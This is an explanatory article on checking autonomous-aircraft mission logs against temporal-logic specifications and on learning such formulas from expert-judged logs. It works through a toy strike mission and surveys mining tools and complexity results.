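# Checking autonomous missions against temporal-logic specifications learned from logs

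## How a mission objective becomes a formula that a log can be checked against

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. Computer scientists first applied it to programs in the late 1970s, and engineers now also use it to state what robots, cars and aircraft should do during a task. Because each statement is a formula, a computer can check it against a recording of what happened.

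An autonomous aircraft's log records the positions, events, weapon releases and outcomes of a single flight. AI agents now fly fighter aircraft in tests, so people already have to decide from such logs whether an aircraft behaved acceptably. The mission's outcome is only part of what they need to consider. A strike aircraft may hit its target and return home even though it used its last weapon while most of the defending fighters were still in the air. A mission commander could reasonably call that a bad flight with a lucky ending. The problem is the order of events, which can't be checked from the final state alone.

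An engineer can write the commander's rule as a formula by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from logs that experts have already judged. The check works the same way in both cases.

### From log to trace

Nobody can evaluate a formula directly on radar tracks and event messages. The engineer first chooses some propositions, statements that are true or false at each moment of the log. For a small strike mission, four are enough:

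- *s*: the striker, the aircraft that carries the weapons for the target, is still flying
- *e*: at least half of the hostile aircraft are down
- *r*: the striker has released its last weapon
- *h*: a weapon has hit the target

A labelling function, which is a small program, connects these statements to the data. It takes the log up to a given step and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step. For *e*, it compares the number of hostile losses so far with the number of hostile aircraft at the start. For *r*, it checks whether the striker's weapon count has reached zero. Running the function on every step produces a sequence of these sets, called the trace. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes the same construction in terms of formal languages, where an execution of a system is a word and each letter is the set of propositions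 true at that point. With four propositions, the alphabet has 2⁴ = 16 letters.

Later stages cannot recover anything the labelling function leaves out. If *s* stays true, the trace looks the same whether a missile missed the striker by five kilometres or by fifty metres. The function also contains decisions that can change the verdict but are not visible in the formula. One is whether a damaged fighter that has turned for home counts as "down". Another is the length of a time step. If the log has one step every ten seconds, a release and a kill eight seconds apart can land in the same step, and the trace then no longer contains their order.

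### The operators of linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for the verification of computer programs. Its formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and add operators that refer to later steps. Two of these are basic:

- **X** *p*, "next": *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* **U** *q*, "until": *q* is true at some step, now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that one.

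"*p* until *q*", written *p* **U** *q*, holds at step *i* exactly when *q* holds at some step *j* ≥ *i* and *p* holds at every step *k* with *i* ≤ *k* < *j*. "Eventually *p*", written **F** *p*, is shorthand for *true* **U** *p*. "Always *p*", written **G** *p*, is shorthand for ¬**F**¬*p*, which means there is no step at which *p* fails.

Readers tend to misread "until". The definition requires *q* to happen, so the formula is false if *q* never does, however long *p* lasts. (A variant called weak until, **W**, drops that requirement.) Once *q* happens, the definition allows *p* to be true or false, whereas in English "he waited until the bus came" implies that the waiting stopped. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the LTL reading, in which *x* may stay true when *y* becomes true, with one in which *x* must turn false at that moment.

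Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single sequence of events, the one that occurred, so it cannot express what could have occurred instead. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must always be able to reach a certain place, a requirement that needs a branching-time logic such as computation tree logic (CTL). LTL also cannot directly express a commander's requirement that the striker have a way out at every moment. The engineer can get round this only by making the labelling function work out at each step, from fuel and threat positions, whether a way out existed, and treating the answer as another proposition.

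### A toy strike mission

With the four propositions above, the commander's objective might read

**G** *s* ∧ **F** *h* ∧ (¬*r* **U** *e*).

The striker survives throughout, a weapon hits the target at some point, and the striker does not release its last weapon before half of the hostile aircraft are down. Each of these three conditions joined by "and" is a clause. The two blocks below each show a five-step log, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The bottom row gives the value of the third clause, the ordering clause, at each step.

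| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Log A:** *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *r* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬*r* **U** *e* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Log B:** *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *r* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬*r* **U** *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

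A program fills in the bottom rows from right to left. At the last step, the clause has the value of *e*. At any earlier step, the clause is true if *e* is true, or if *r* is false and the clause is true at the next step. The verdict on the whole log is the value at step 0.

In Log A, **G** *s* holds because *s* is 1 in every column, and **F** *h* holds because *h* is 1 at step 4. The ordering clause holds because *e* first becomes true at step 2, and the striker still has its last weapon at steps 0 and 1. All three clauses hold, so the log satisfies the formula.

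Log B also has *s* true throughout and *h* true at step 4. But *e* first becomes true at step 3, so "until" requires *r* to be false at steps 0, 1 and 2, and *r* is true at step 2. Using step 4 for *e* instead does not help, because *r* would then have to be false at step 3 as well. The ordering clause is therefore false, which makes the whole formula false.

The two logs have the same last column, in which the striker is flying, the fighters are down, the weapons are gone and the target has taken a hit. Any rule that depends only on how the mission ended must therefore give both flights the same mark.

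A monitor is a program that reads the trace and reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It can sometimes decide before the log ends. In Log B it can report a violation at step 2, because no later event can put the release after the losses. In Log A the ordering clause cannot be violated from step 2 onwards, **F** *h* is undecided until step 4, and **G** *s* is undecided until the log ends.

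### What changes when the log ends

Pnueli's logic describes infinite sequences, which suits programs meant to run forever, but a log is finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi examine the version in which time ends at the last recorded step. The step *j* in the definition of "until" must then lie within the trace, and **X** *p* is false at the last step because there is no next step. The toy formula keeps its natural meaning under these rules, but some others do not.

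The formula **G F** *p* means "always eventually *p*". On an infinite sequence, it requires *p* to happen infinitely often, as when a drone keeps returning to a checkpoint. On a finite trace, "eventually *p*" must also hold at the last step, where "eventually" can only mean "now". De Giacomo and Vardi show that the formula then reduces to "*p* is true at the last step", as does **F G** *p*. A drone would therefore fail if it was elsewhere when the recording stopped, even after passing over the checkpoint fifty times, and would pass if it first arrived there on the final step.

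The response formula **G**(*p* → **F** *q*), "whenever *p* happens, *q* follows", keeps a useful meaning on a finite log, but the result can depend on where the recording ends. If a missile warning sounds just before the recording ends and the evasive turn comes just after, the log counts as a violation.

There are competing conventions for "next", and they can give different verdicts on the same log. Suppose a rule requires the aircraft to be turning one step after every warning, and a warning occurs on the last step. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of a trace, from a weak next, which is true there. The log violates the rule under strong next but satisfies it under weak next. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* studies a third approach, common in automated planning, which extends the trace by repeating its last state forever. The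 verdict then depends on whether the aircraft was already turning when the warning came. A requirement that uses "next" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the convention.

### Time limits and margins

LTL formulas count time in steps and are either true or false. Many air missions have deadlines in seconds and distances in kilometres, and a commander may want to know how narrowly a flight met these requirements. Signal temporal logic (STL) is designed for such data. Its basic statements compare a measured signal with a constant, as in *d* ≥ 10, and its temporal operators have time intervals.

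Suppose that for the first 60 seconds after crossing a border the striker must stay at least 10 km from the nearest hostile aircraft. With *d* for that distance in kilometres, the formula is **G**[0,60] (*d* ≥ 10). The log has these samples:

| Time (s) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* (km) | 24 | 18 | 13 | 11.5 | 14 |
| *d* − 10 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

"Always" takes the smallest of the margins, so the flight satisfies the formula by 1.5 km. If the distance at 45 seconds had been 9.2 km, the result would have been −0.8 km, a violation by 800 metres. This signed margin is the robustness of the log with respect to the formula. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) applies the same arithmetic to a signal that must stay above 3. It treats "always" as a long "and" over time, and "eventually" as a long "or". "And" takes the minimum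 of its parts, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

Positive robustness means the log satisfies the formula, and negative robustness means the log violates it. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* that zero is inconclusive. For example, at exactly 10 km, both *d* ≥ 10 and its negation have robustness 0, so the value doesn't show which one holds.

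"Until" combines the two operations. In the worked example by Koll and colleagues, (*x* ≥ 0) **U**[4,9] ¬(*x* ≥ 10) means that *x* is below 10 at some moment between 4 and 9 seconds from the start, and has stayed at or above 0 before that moment. The signal is 3 at the start, 11 at 5 seconds, −2 at 7 seconds and −3 at 10 seconds, so two samples lie inside the window. The sample at 5 seconds scores −1 because *x* is above 10 by 1. At 7 seconds, *x* is below 10 by 12, and the earlier samples were above 0 by 3 and by 11, so the score is the smallest of these, 3. The robustness is the higher of the two scores, 3. The negative value at 7 seconds doesn't lower the score there, because the left-hand condition applies only before that moment.

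Robustness carries more information than a true-or-false verdict, but the minimum depends on one sample, so a flight that came close to the 10 km limit once can score the same as one that stayed close to it for a full minute. The calculation also ignores the gaps between samples, so the striker above might have dipped under 10 km at second 40 without being detected. Units matter when a formula has several clauses. Sogokon and colleagues write the common "reach-avoid" requirement as **F**[0,*T*] *Target* ∧ **G**[0,*T*] *Safe*, which means reaching the target within *T* time units and staying safe meanwhile. If a flight meets the first clause by 15 metres and the second by 1.5 km, the overall robustness is 0.015 with everything in kilometres. If the engineer leaves the first margin in metres and the second in kilometres, the result is 1.5, and the second clause wrongly appears to have the smaller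 margin.

### Patterns that recur

Most mission requirements follow a small number of patterns. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues extracted 245 plain-English mission requirements from 306 papers, published over five years in four robotics conferences and journals, and sorted them by the problem each one posed. Their catalogue has 22 patterns, each with a template formula. Ten cover movement, six cover avoidance and six cover reactions to a trigger. The three clauses of the toy mission match the templates for global avoidance (never lose the striker), visit (hit the target) and past avoidance (no last release before the losses), though the catalogue's examples concern robots entering rooms. The table lists some of the templates with their meanings in an air mission.

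| Pattern | Formula | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Global avoidance | **G** ¬*p* | The aircraft never enters the no-fly zone |
| Visit | **F** *p* | A weapon hits the target |
| Past avoidance | ¬*p* **U** *q* | No last release before half of the hostile aircraft are down |
| Future avoidance | **G**(*p* → **G** ¬*q*) | After the recall order, no more weapon releases |
| Delayed reaction | **G**(*p* → **F** *q*) | After every missile warning, the aircraft turns away at some point |
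| Ordered visit | **F**(*p* ∧ **F** *q*) ∧ (¬*q* **U** *p*) | Waypoint 1, then waypoint 2, and never 2 first |

Menghi and colleagues discuss the instruction that a robot shall visit the kitchen and the office. The instruction may or may not imply an order. If it does, an expert might write **F**(*kitchen* ∧ **F** *office*), which looks right but also admits a robot that enters the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. The second half of the ordered-visit formula, ¬*office* **U** *kitchen*, excludes that run.

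The same mistake can be made in the toy mission. "First, half of the hostile aircraft go down, then the striker releases its last weapon" could easily be written as **F**(*e* ∧ **F** *r*), but Log B satisfies that formula. At step 3 *e* is true, and *r* is also true because a weapon once released stays released. The check would therefore accept the faulty order of events that the commander objected to, without a warning.

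Menghi and colleagues collected 1,251 existing mission specifications from robot development tools and research papers, and could obtain 1,154 of them (about 92%) from the patterns in the catalogue. They added some patterns during the evaluation, which may have inflated the figure slightly. The specifications were for mobile robots, and missions with explicit time limits were out of scope, so applying the patterns to air combat is an inference from similarity of form.

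Some templates also need rewriting before use on logs. All five patrolling patterns use "always eventually", which suits the infinite traces of the catalogue. But a log is a finite trace, on which "keep visiting *A* and keep visiting *B*" is equivalent to "be at *A* and at *B* on the last step", which is impossible for an aircraft if the two places are apart.

### Checking the system and checking the formula

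Specification mining produces a formula from logs. Monitoring takes a formula and a trace and produces a verdict. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) calls this offline monitoring when the entire trace is already available, for instance in a log file. Verification checks more broadly whether a system meets a given specification, ideally in every situation that a model of the system allows, so one log that satisfies the specification is only weak evidence that the system meets it. Validation checks whether the specification expresses what people want.

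The toy mission shows that an autopilot can pass verification and still fail validation. Even an autopilot proved to satisfy the formula in every possible engagement might not do what the commander wants. The proposition *r* concerns only the *last* weapon, so an autopilot with four weapons could fire three on crossing the border, wait until half of the hostile aircraft are down, and then release the fourth. Every log would pass. The formula can also be too strict. A striker that destroys the target with its first weapon and flies home with the rest, while most of the hostile aircraft are still up, violates the ordering clause because "until" requires *e* to happen. It would pass with weak until. The commander has to choose between the two versions, because verification takes the formula as given.

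Sogokon and colleagues describe a case from civil aviation in which Webster and colleagues set out to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air. They used model checking, an automated search through the behaviours of a model. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the team formalised three short passages, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on with danger of collision shall each turn right. The result holds for the real aircraft only if the formulas mean what the English text means and the model is faithful to the aircraft, so both need checking. The phrase "danger of collision" gives no number, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one. Sogokon and colleagues add that requirements which refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do cannot at present be formalised.

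People often make mistakes when translating even clear English into LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports on three written surveys and one talk-aloud round with researchers and learners over two years, in which this step, which specification writers have to take, was the most common source of errors. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the work to finite traces in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* and found mistakes even among experts. Specialists' own papers can contain mistakes too. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" reverses its two sides, although their formal definition a few lines later is correct.

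Neider and Roy consider obtaining specifications a major bottleneck for formal methods. Verification tools need a usable formula, and writing one by hand is slow and error-prone. An expert who cannot write the formula may still be able to judge whether a finished mission went well, and specification mining uses such judgements as input.

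## What a set of logs can and cannot determine

An expert accepts or rejects each logged mission. The labelling function turns the logs of accepted missions into a set *P* of traces and the logs of rejected missions into a set *N*. A formula is consistent with *P* and *N* if every trace in *P* satisfies it and every trace in *N* violates it. Neider and Roy define the mining problem as finding a consistent LTL formula of the smallest possible size.

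The condition on size matters because the problem is trivial without it. Given an accepted trace *u* and a rejected trace *v*, one can find the first step at which they differ and write that difference as a formula with the right number of "next" operators. This formula is true of *u* and false of *v*. For each accepted trace, one joins its formulas against all the rejected traces with "and", then joins the results with "or". (Neider and Roy's survey swaps the two connectives, which does not work in general.) The final formula fits every log, but it only lists differences between particular flights, and there is no reason to trust it on a new flight.

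A short formula cannot contain such a list, so miners use size as a stand-in for generality. This preference comes from the engineer rather than the logs. There is also more than one way to measure size. Neider and Roy count distinct subformulas, while Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, count every symbol. The formula (*p* **U** **G** *q*) ∨ **X** **G** *q* has size 6 by the first count and 8 by the second, so two miners that each guarantee the smallest formula can return different ones.

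### Four rules for two flights

In the toy strike mission, the commander accepted Log A, with half of the hostile aircraft down at step 2 and the last weapon released at step 3, and rejected Log B, where the order was reversed. At least four formulas with different meanings are consistent with these two verdicts. They disagree about three further flights:

- Flight C repeats Log A with the losses, the release and the hit each one step later.
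- In Flight D, the losses reach half and the last weapon leaves in the same step, step 2.
- In Flight E, the striker hits the target with its first weapon and takes the last one home, while most of the hostile aircraft stay up.

| Formula | Log A | Log B | Flight C | Flight D | Flight E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** **X** *e* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬*r* **U** *e* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **G**(*r* → *e*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
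| **F**(*e* ∧ ¬*r*) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest of the four is **X** **X** *e*, "half of the hostile aircraft are down at step 2". It has three symbols, and no other formula with three or fewer accepts Log A and rejects Log B. A miner that follows the definition exactly will therefore return this rule about timing, which doesn't mention weapons, instead of the commander's ordering clause, which needs four symbols. The two original logs cannot determine which candidate is correct, but an expert could do so by judging flights like C, D and E, which the candidates classify differently.

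The commander's other clauses, **G** *s* and **F** *h*, are true of both logs, so a miner can't use them to tell the logs apart. They can enter the learned specification only after the expert rejects a flight that lost the striker or missed the target, and only if no other clause already excludes that flight. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an office robot that empties waste bins in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. From one good run and one bad run, a miner can learn that the robot must visit the office first and the container afterwards. The requirement to stay out of a wet area appears only after two more bad runs in which the robot drives through it.

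A miner can also add a requirement that does not exist. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) show this in *Mining Beyond the Bools* using FrozenLake, a standard grid game in which a player has to reach a goal without stepping into holes in the ice. From two wins and two losses, their miner learned correctly that the player must eventually reach the goal. It also learned that the player must never move up, because that rule happened to separate the wins from the losses. A controller built from this specification moved the player straight down into a hole. With that loss added to the data, the miner replaced the rule with a ban on two of the three holes, and the next controller moved the player into the third. The miner found the right rule only after that failure. Each correction required a failure, which does little harm in a game or a simulator but is very expensive in flight.

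More logs rule out more candidate formulas. If a wrong formula had an independent 50% chance of matching the expert's label on each log, it would match all *n* labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about one in a million wrong formulas would survive 20 logs. Logs of real missions usually rule out fewer, because crews train to fly the same tactics and a coincidence in one accepted log is likely to recur in the next. A hundred similar flights may rule out only slightly more formulas than ten varied ones.

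### When every log is a success

Neider and Roy point out that producing rejected logs may be infeasible or dangerous for autonomous vehicles and medical devices. But without rejected logs (*N* empty), the smallest consistent formula is *true*, which every trace satisfies. At the other extreme, a formula can spell out which propositions held at each step of each accepted log, which rejects every flight that is not an exact repeat. Both formulas fit the data, as do countless others in between, so a method that learns only from accepted logs needs a separate criterion for how strict the formula should be.

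One method in Neider and Roy's survey fixes a maximum size and looks for a formula that is true of all accepted logs and as specific as possible, meaning that no other such formula within the limit implies it. A solver proposes a formula. If a more specific one exists, the program constructs an artificial rejected trace that pushes the search towards it, and repeats the process until no more specific formula exists. The result depends heavily on the size limit. Given only Log A and a limit of three symbols, **G** *s* and **X** **X** *e* both qualify, because neither implies the other and no more specific formula fits within the limit. A generous limit again allows a formula that transcribes the log step by step.

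Other methods use knowledge of the domain instead of a size limit. Chou, Ozay and Berenson learn formulas from demonstrations of a task, and add a cost function that favours formulas that describe the demonstrations tightly. Bayesian methods assign each formula a probability before using any logs. Template methods allow only formulas of certain shapes.

The principle also depends on what people want from the result. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications*, Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli (2025) narrowed over 3,000 papers to 110 about hardware and software. Engineers in that field use mined formulas to document a design, compare its behaviour with the original specification, and spot behaviour caused by a design error or malicious code. In all of these uses, the formula describes what a system does, and an engineer then decides whether the system should do it.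 If an autopilot turns left after every release, a mining tool will report that pattern just as it reports a real requirement. The pattern is useful in a description of the system, but it would be a spurious clause in a mission specification.

### What a wrong label does

Experts make mistakes and disagree with each other. Suppose the commander wrongly rejects Flight C, which is Log A delayed by one step. All three formulas about weapons accept Flight C, so this one wrong label eliminates every sensible candidate. The formula **X** **X** *e* remains because it happens to fit all three logs.

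Specification miners for noisy data allow some errors. They define a formula's loss as the share of logs it misclassifies, and either minimise the loss or accept any formula whose loss is below a chosen tolerance. Constraint solvers can do this through maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), where the solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as it can. The rules for a well-formed formula are hard constraints, and agreement with each log is a soft constraint.

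When failures are rare, a formula can stay within the tolerance even if it misclassifies every rejected log. With 95 accepted logs, 5 rejected logs and a tolerance of 5%, the formula *true* does this because it accepts every log. An engineer can avoid this by counting errors on accepted and rejected logs separately. Raha and colleagues found that their miner was faster than a MaxSAT tool at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, but their comparison of running times doesn't show how often either tool recovers the right rule from mislabelled logs.

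### The cost of finding the smallest formula

Mascle and colleagues worked out how hard the mining problem is for formulas without "until" and without negation, built from "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or". The answer depends on which operators the miner may use together. The problem is NP-complete if they include any of these pairs:

- "next" with "and"
- "next" with "or"
- "eventually" with "and"
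- "always" with "or"

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The NP-completeness result holds even if the traces use only two or three different letters. If the logic has none of the four pairs of operators and the alphabet is fixed, a program can find the smallest formula in polynomial time. Even simple mission objectives make the problem hard, since "hit the target and reach home" combines "eventually" with "and". *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows that the problem is also hard for the full logic, including "until", and for the branching-time logic CTL.

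In some cases, a fast algorithm can find a formula that is close to the smallest possible. For formulas built from "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues give one whose result is at most three times the minimum size. This corrects a claim in their 2021 conference paper, which had put the best achievable ratio to the minimum much higher. For formulas built from "eventually" and "and", if the alphabet can grow with the input, no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio below roughly the natural logarithm of the number of traces, unless P = NP.

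These are all worst-case results, and a particular set of mission logs may be easy. Mascle and colleagues bound the running time of plain exhaustive search by a multiple of (4|Σ| + 20)ᵏ · *n* · ℓ, for |Σ| letters, formulas of up to *k* symbols, and *n* traces of length ℓ. With four letters, allowing one more symbol in the formula multiplies the bound by 36, while doubling the number of logs only doubles it. Practical methods differ mainly in how they reduce the exponential factor.

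### Filling in templates

The simplest way to learn a specification from logs is to fix the shape of the formula in advance. Texada, a tool that Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh published in 2015, takes a set of logs and an LTL template with placeholders for propositions. It tries every way of filling the placeholders and returns all the resulting formulas that hold in the logs, so it misses only formulas with a different shape. With *m* propositions and *k* placeholders, there are at most *mᵏ* formulas to check, so 50 propositions and three placeholders give up to 125,000.

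The past-avoidance template ¬? **U** ? can be filled with two different propositions from the toy mission in 12 ways. Six of the resulting formulas hold in Log A. Three of these end in *s* and are worthless, because the striker is already flying at step 0. The other three are ¬*r* **U** *e*, which is the commander's rule; ¬*h* **U** *e*, "no hit before half of the hostile aircraft are down"; and ¬*h* **U** *r*, "no hit before the last release". The last would forbid the striker to hit the target with anything but its final weapon. Log A alone gives no reason to prefer any one of these three formulas to the others.

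Of the six formulas, only ¬*r* **U** *e* fails on log B, so two logs and a template were enough to isolate the right clause. An unrestricted search for the smallest formula had returned **X** **X** *e*. The better result depended mostly on the template, and whoever chose it already suspected that the order of two events mattered. A catalogue of common mission patterns, like that of Menghi and colleagues, is a natural source of such guesses. Later tools allow looser templates. Lutz, Neider and Roy's sketches, for instance, can leave out operators and whole subformulas as well as propositions.

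### Handing the search to a solver

In 2018, Neider and Gavran instead translated the mining problem into propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, which industrial solvers are very good at. For each size *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, their program writes a propositional formula with two parts. The first part describes the structure of an unknown LTL formula, with variables such as "node 3 is an *until*" and "the left branch of node 3 is node 1", and ensures that the pieces fit together. The second part has variables for the truth of each node at each step of each log. It encodes the definitions of the operators and requires the whole LTL formula to be true at the start of every accepted log and false at the start of every rejected one.

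If the solver finds a solution, the program reads the LTL formula from the variables. If not, no consistent formula of that size exists, and the program tries the next size. The result is therefore always a consistent formula of the smallest possible size. On Logs A and B, the solver would find no solution at sizes 1 and 2, and the program would return **X** **X** *e* at size 3. Neider and Roy find that most later constraint-based miners use very similar encodings, even where the solver or underlying theory differs.

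The guarantee takes a lot of computing time. Raha and colleagues ran the SAT-based tool, FLIE, on 256 sets of 50 to 2,000 traces, each trace 8 to 15 steps long. FLIE exceeded the 15-minute limit per set on 85 of them. On the 170 sets that FLIE and two other tools all solved, the formulas had at most seven symbols, fewer than the ten in the toy objective **G** *s* ∧ **F** *h* ∧ (¬*r* **U** *e*).

### Enumerating formulas

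Scarlet, a miner by Raha and colleagues, does not guarantee the smallest formula. It starts with directed formulas, which fix an order of events. For example, **F**(*p* ∧ **F** *q*) means that *p* eventually occurs, and *q* occurs then or later. For every directed formula and every log, Scarlet stores the steps at which the formula's sequence of events can end. It can then add another event to the formula just by looking up where that event occurs after those steps. It also builds mirror-image formulas with "always" and "or".

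These building blocks usually fail to separate the logs on their own, so Scarlet combines them. It scores each by the number of logs it classifies correctly, divided by √size + 1, and joins the five best with all the others by "and" and "or". It keeps combinations that improve the score. When Scarlet finds a consistent formula, it stores it and continues looking for smaller ones, so a user who stops the program early usually still has a result.

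Every formula that Scarlet returns in its exact mode is consistent. A version without the limit of five would also find a consistent formula whenever one exists in which "eventually" and "always" are not nested, but the actual program does not guarantee this. Scarlet's formulas cannot contain "until". This does not matter for the toy mission, because *e* and *r* stay true once they become true, so **G**(*r* → *e*) ∧ **F** *e* gives the same verdict as ¬*r* **U** *e* on every log. For propositions that can become false again, such as "the radar has a lock", there is in general no equivalent formula without "until".

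Scarlet ran out of time on only 13 of the 256 test sets. Where all tools finished, its formulas had an average size of 3.21, barely longer than FLIE's 3.07. In a test of scale, it learned "visit three regions in any order" from up to 50,000 ten-step traces, but it failed to learn "visit three regions in this order" from 6,000 traces onwards. The lower figure is more relevant because the strike commander cares about rules of order.

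Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger moved the search to graphics processors in 2024. Their program enumerates formulas from small to large and represents each one by a row of bits per log, with one bit for each step. Most operators then become a few fast bit operations. On Log A, the row for *e* is 00111. "Next" shifts the row to the left, which gives 01110 for **X** *e* and 11100 for **X** **X** *e*. The first bit shows whether the log satisfies the formula, so Log A satisfies **X** **X** *e*. On Log B, the rows are 00011, 00110 and 01100, so Log B does not satisfy it. A graphics processor carries out many of these operations in parallel.

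The program saves more work by discarding any formula whose bits match those of an earlier one on all logs. In Logs A and B, the proposition *s* and the formula **G** *s* both have the row 11111, so the program keeps *s*, "the striker is flying at the start", and drops **G** *s*, "the striker survives". These are very different requirements, and the program can drop one without losing the ability to separate the logs only because both have the same values on them. When the set of logs is too large, the program splits it, solves the parts and joins the results with "and" or "or". The resulting formula is still consistent but can be longer than necessary.

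In *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) combine these ideas in Bolt, a tool that runs on ordinary processors. Bolt first enumerates all formulas of up to eight symbols, bitwise in the same way. It then stops adding temporal operators and only combines the formulas it has using "and" and "or", keeping the 100 most promising at each size. They tested Bolt on 15,595 tasks with a limit of one minute each. Each task had up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected traces of 16, 32 or 64 steps.

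| Tasks generated from | Number of tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested "until" formulas | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Several events in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| One accepted trace and near-copies of it as rejected traces | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| All ten families | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |

The graphics-processor program did even better than Bolt on the tasks it could handle, with 10,948 out of 11,038 against Bolt's 10,259. But it cannot process traces of 64 steps or more, which is about a minute of flight at one step per second. Bathie and colleagues also report that Scarlet cannot reliably learn formulas with more than 15 symbols.

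These results measure speed and formula size. A tool solves a task when it finds any formula that fits the traces, even if a different formula generated them. Scarlet has no "until" operator but solved 1,188 tasks built from "until" formulas, so it must have returned other formulas that fit. Raha and colleagues also noticed that a much smaller formula can often separate traces drawn at random from a known one. Good benchmark scores are therefore evidence that miners can search large spaces, but only weak evidence that they recover the intended rule.

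Neider and Roy describe methods that train a graph neural network on the traces and extract a formula from its weights. These methods can handle large, noisy data sets but lack the guarantees of the exact methods. Their survey also covers large language models that translate English requirements into LTL. A program can test such a translation on the labelled logs like any other candidate formula. Passing that test does not show that the translation is correct, since **X** **X** *e* also passes.

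### Thresholds and time limits

In signal temporal logic, a miner also has to find the constants in a formula. The usual approach is to fix the formula's form and then fit the constants. Take **G**[0,60] (*d* ≥ *c*), "stay at least *c* kilometres from the nearest hostile aircraft for the first 60 seconds". Suppose the closest approach in that time was 11.5 km in an accepted flight and 6.2 km in a rejected one. Any *c* above 6.2 and up to 11.5 then fits both flights. A program can find the ends of this range quickly, because raising *c* can only make the formula harder to satisfy, but the logs don't determine which value within it to choose. Choosing 11.5 rejects any flight that comes closer than the accepted one did, while choosing the midpoint, 8.85, leaves equal room on both sides.

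With two unknown constants, the tightest fit is no longer unique. The accepted flight had distances of 24, 18, 13, 11.5 and 14 km at 15-second intervals. If the time limit is also unknown, the flight supports "at least 18 km for 15 seconds", "at least 13 km for 30 seconds" and "at least 11.5 km for 60 seconds". None of the three implies another, and raising the distance in any of them would reject the flight. A program can find all the tightest combinations of distance and time, but a person has to choose one.

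Decision trees remove the need to fix the whole formula in advance. The method that Bombara, Vasile and colleagues published in 2016 starts with simple STL conditions, such as keeping a distance throughout an interval or reaching an altitude at some point in it. It picks the condition and constants that best separate accepted from rejected logs, splits the logs by that condition, and repeats this on each branch. It then joins the conditions along each path ending in "accepted" with "and", and joins those paths with "or". The resulting formula might be "stay 9 km away for the first minute, or, failing that, be above 9,000 metres within 20 seconds".

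The program chooses each split without looking ahead, so the final formula may not be small. Raha and colleagues tried using decision trees to combine their LTL building blocks. The trees always produced a consistent formula, but the formulas were far too large to serve as explanations. Neider and Roy count only a handful of methods that search for STL formulas of arbitrary structure.

### Requirements about probabilities

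All of these methods assume that each log can be judged on its own. Air combat involves chance, so a sound tactic can lose an engagement and a reckless one can win. A commander's actual requirement may be that the striker survives at least 95% of flights, which no single log can satisfy or violate.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents PriTL, a tool that learns an LTL formula and a probability threshold to separate good behaviour from bad. Its input is a set of Markov chains, some representing good behaviour and others bad. Each chain lists a system's states and the probability of each move between them. PriTL enumerates LTL formulas and computes the exact probability that each chain satisfies each formula. If the lowest probability among the good chains exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than a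 set tolerance, the tool places the threshold halfway between the two. Otherwise it tries combining formulas with "and" and "or". The search is exhaustive within its limits on formula size and nesting, so if it returns nothing, no single formula with a threshold within those limits separates the two groups by that margin.

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on samples of 10 to 60 chains from agents in a slippery version of FrozenLake with two campsites, *a* and *b*. One task was to visit *a* and then *b*. From 10 chains, the tool learned only that the agent reaches *b* with a probability above 0.97. From larger samples, it also learned that the agent reaches *a* with a probability above 0.94. The second formula is more precise, as Roy and colleagues say, but neither formula includes the order of the visits. Presumably the bad agents failed by not reaching the campsites, so the chains contained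 no evidence about order, just as Logs A and B contain none about the striker's survival.

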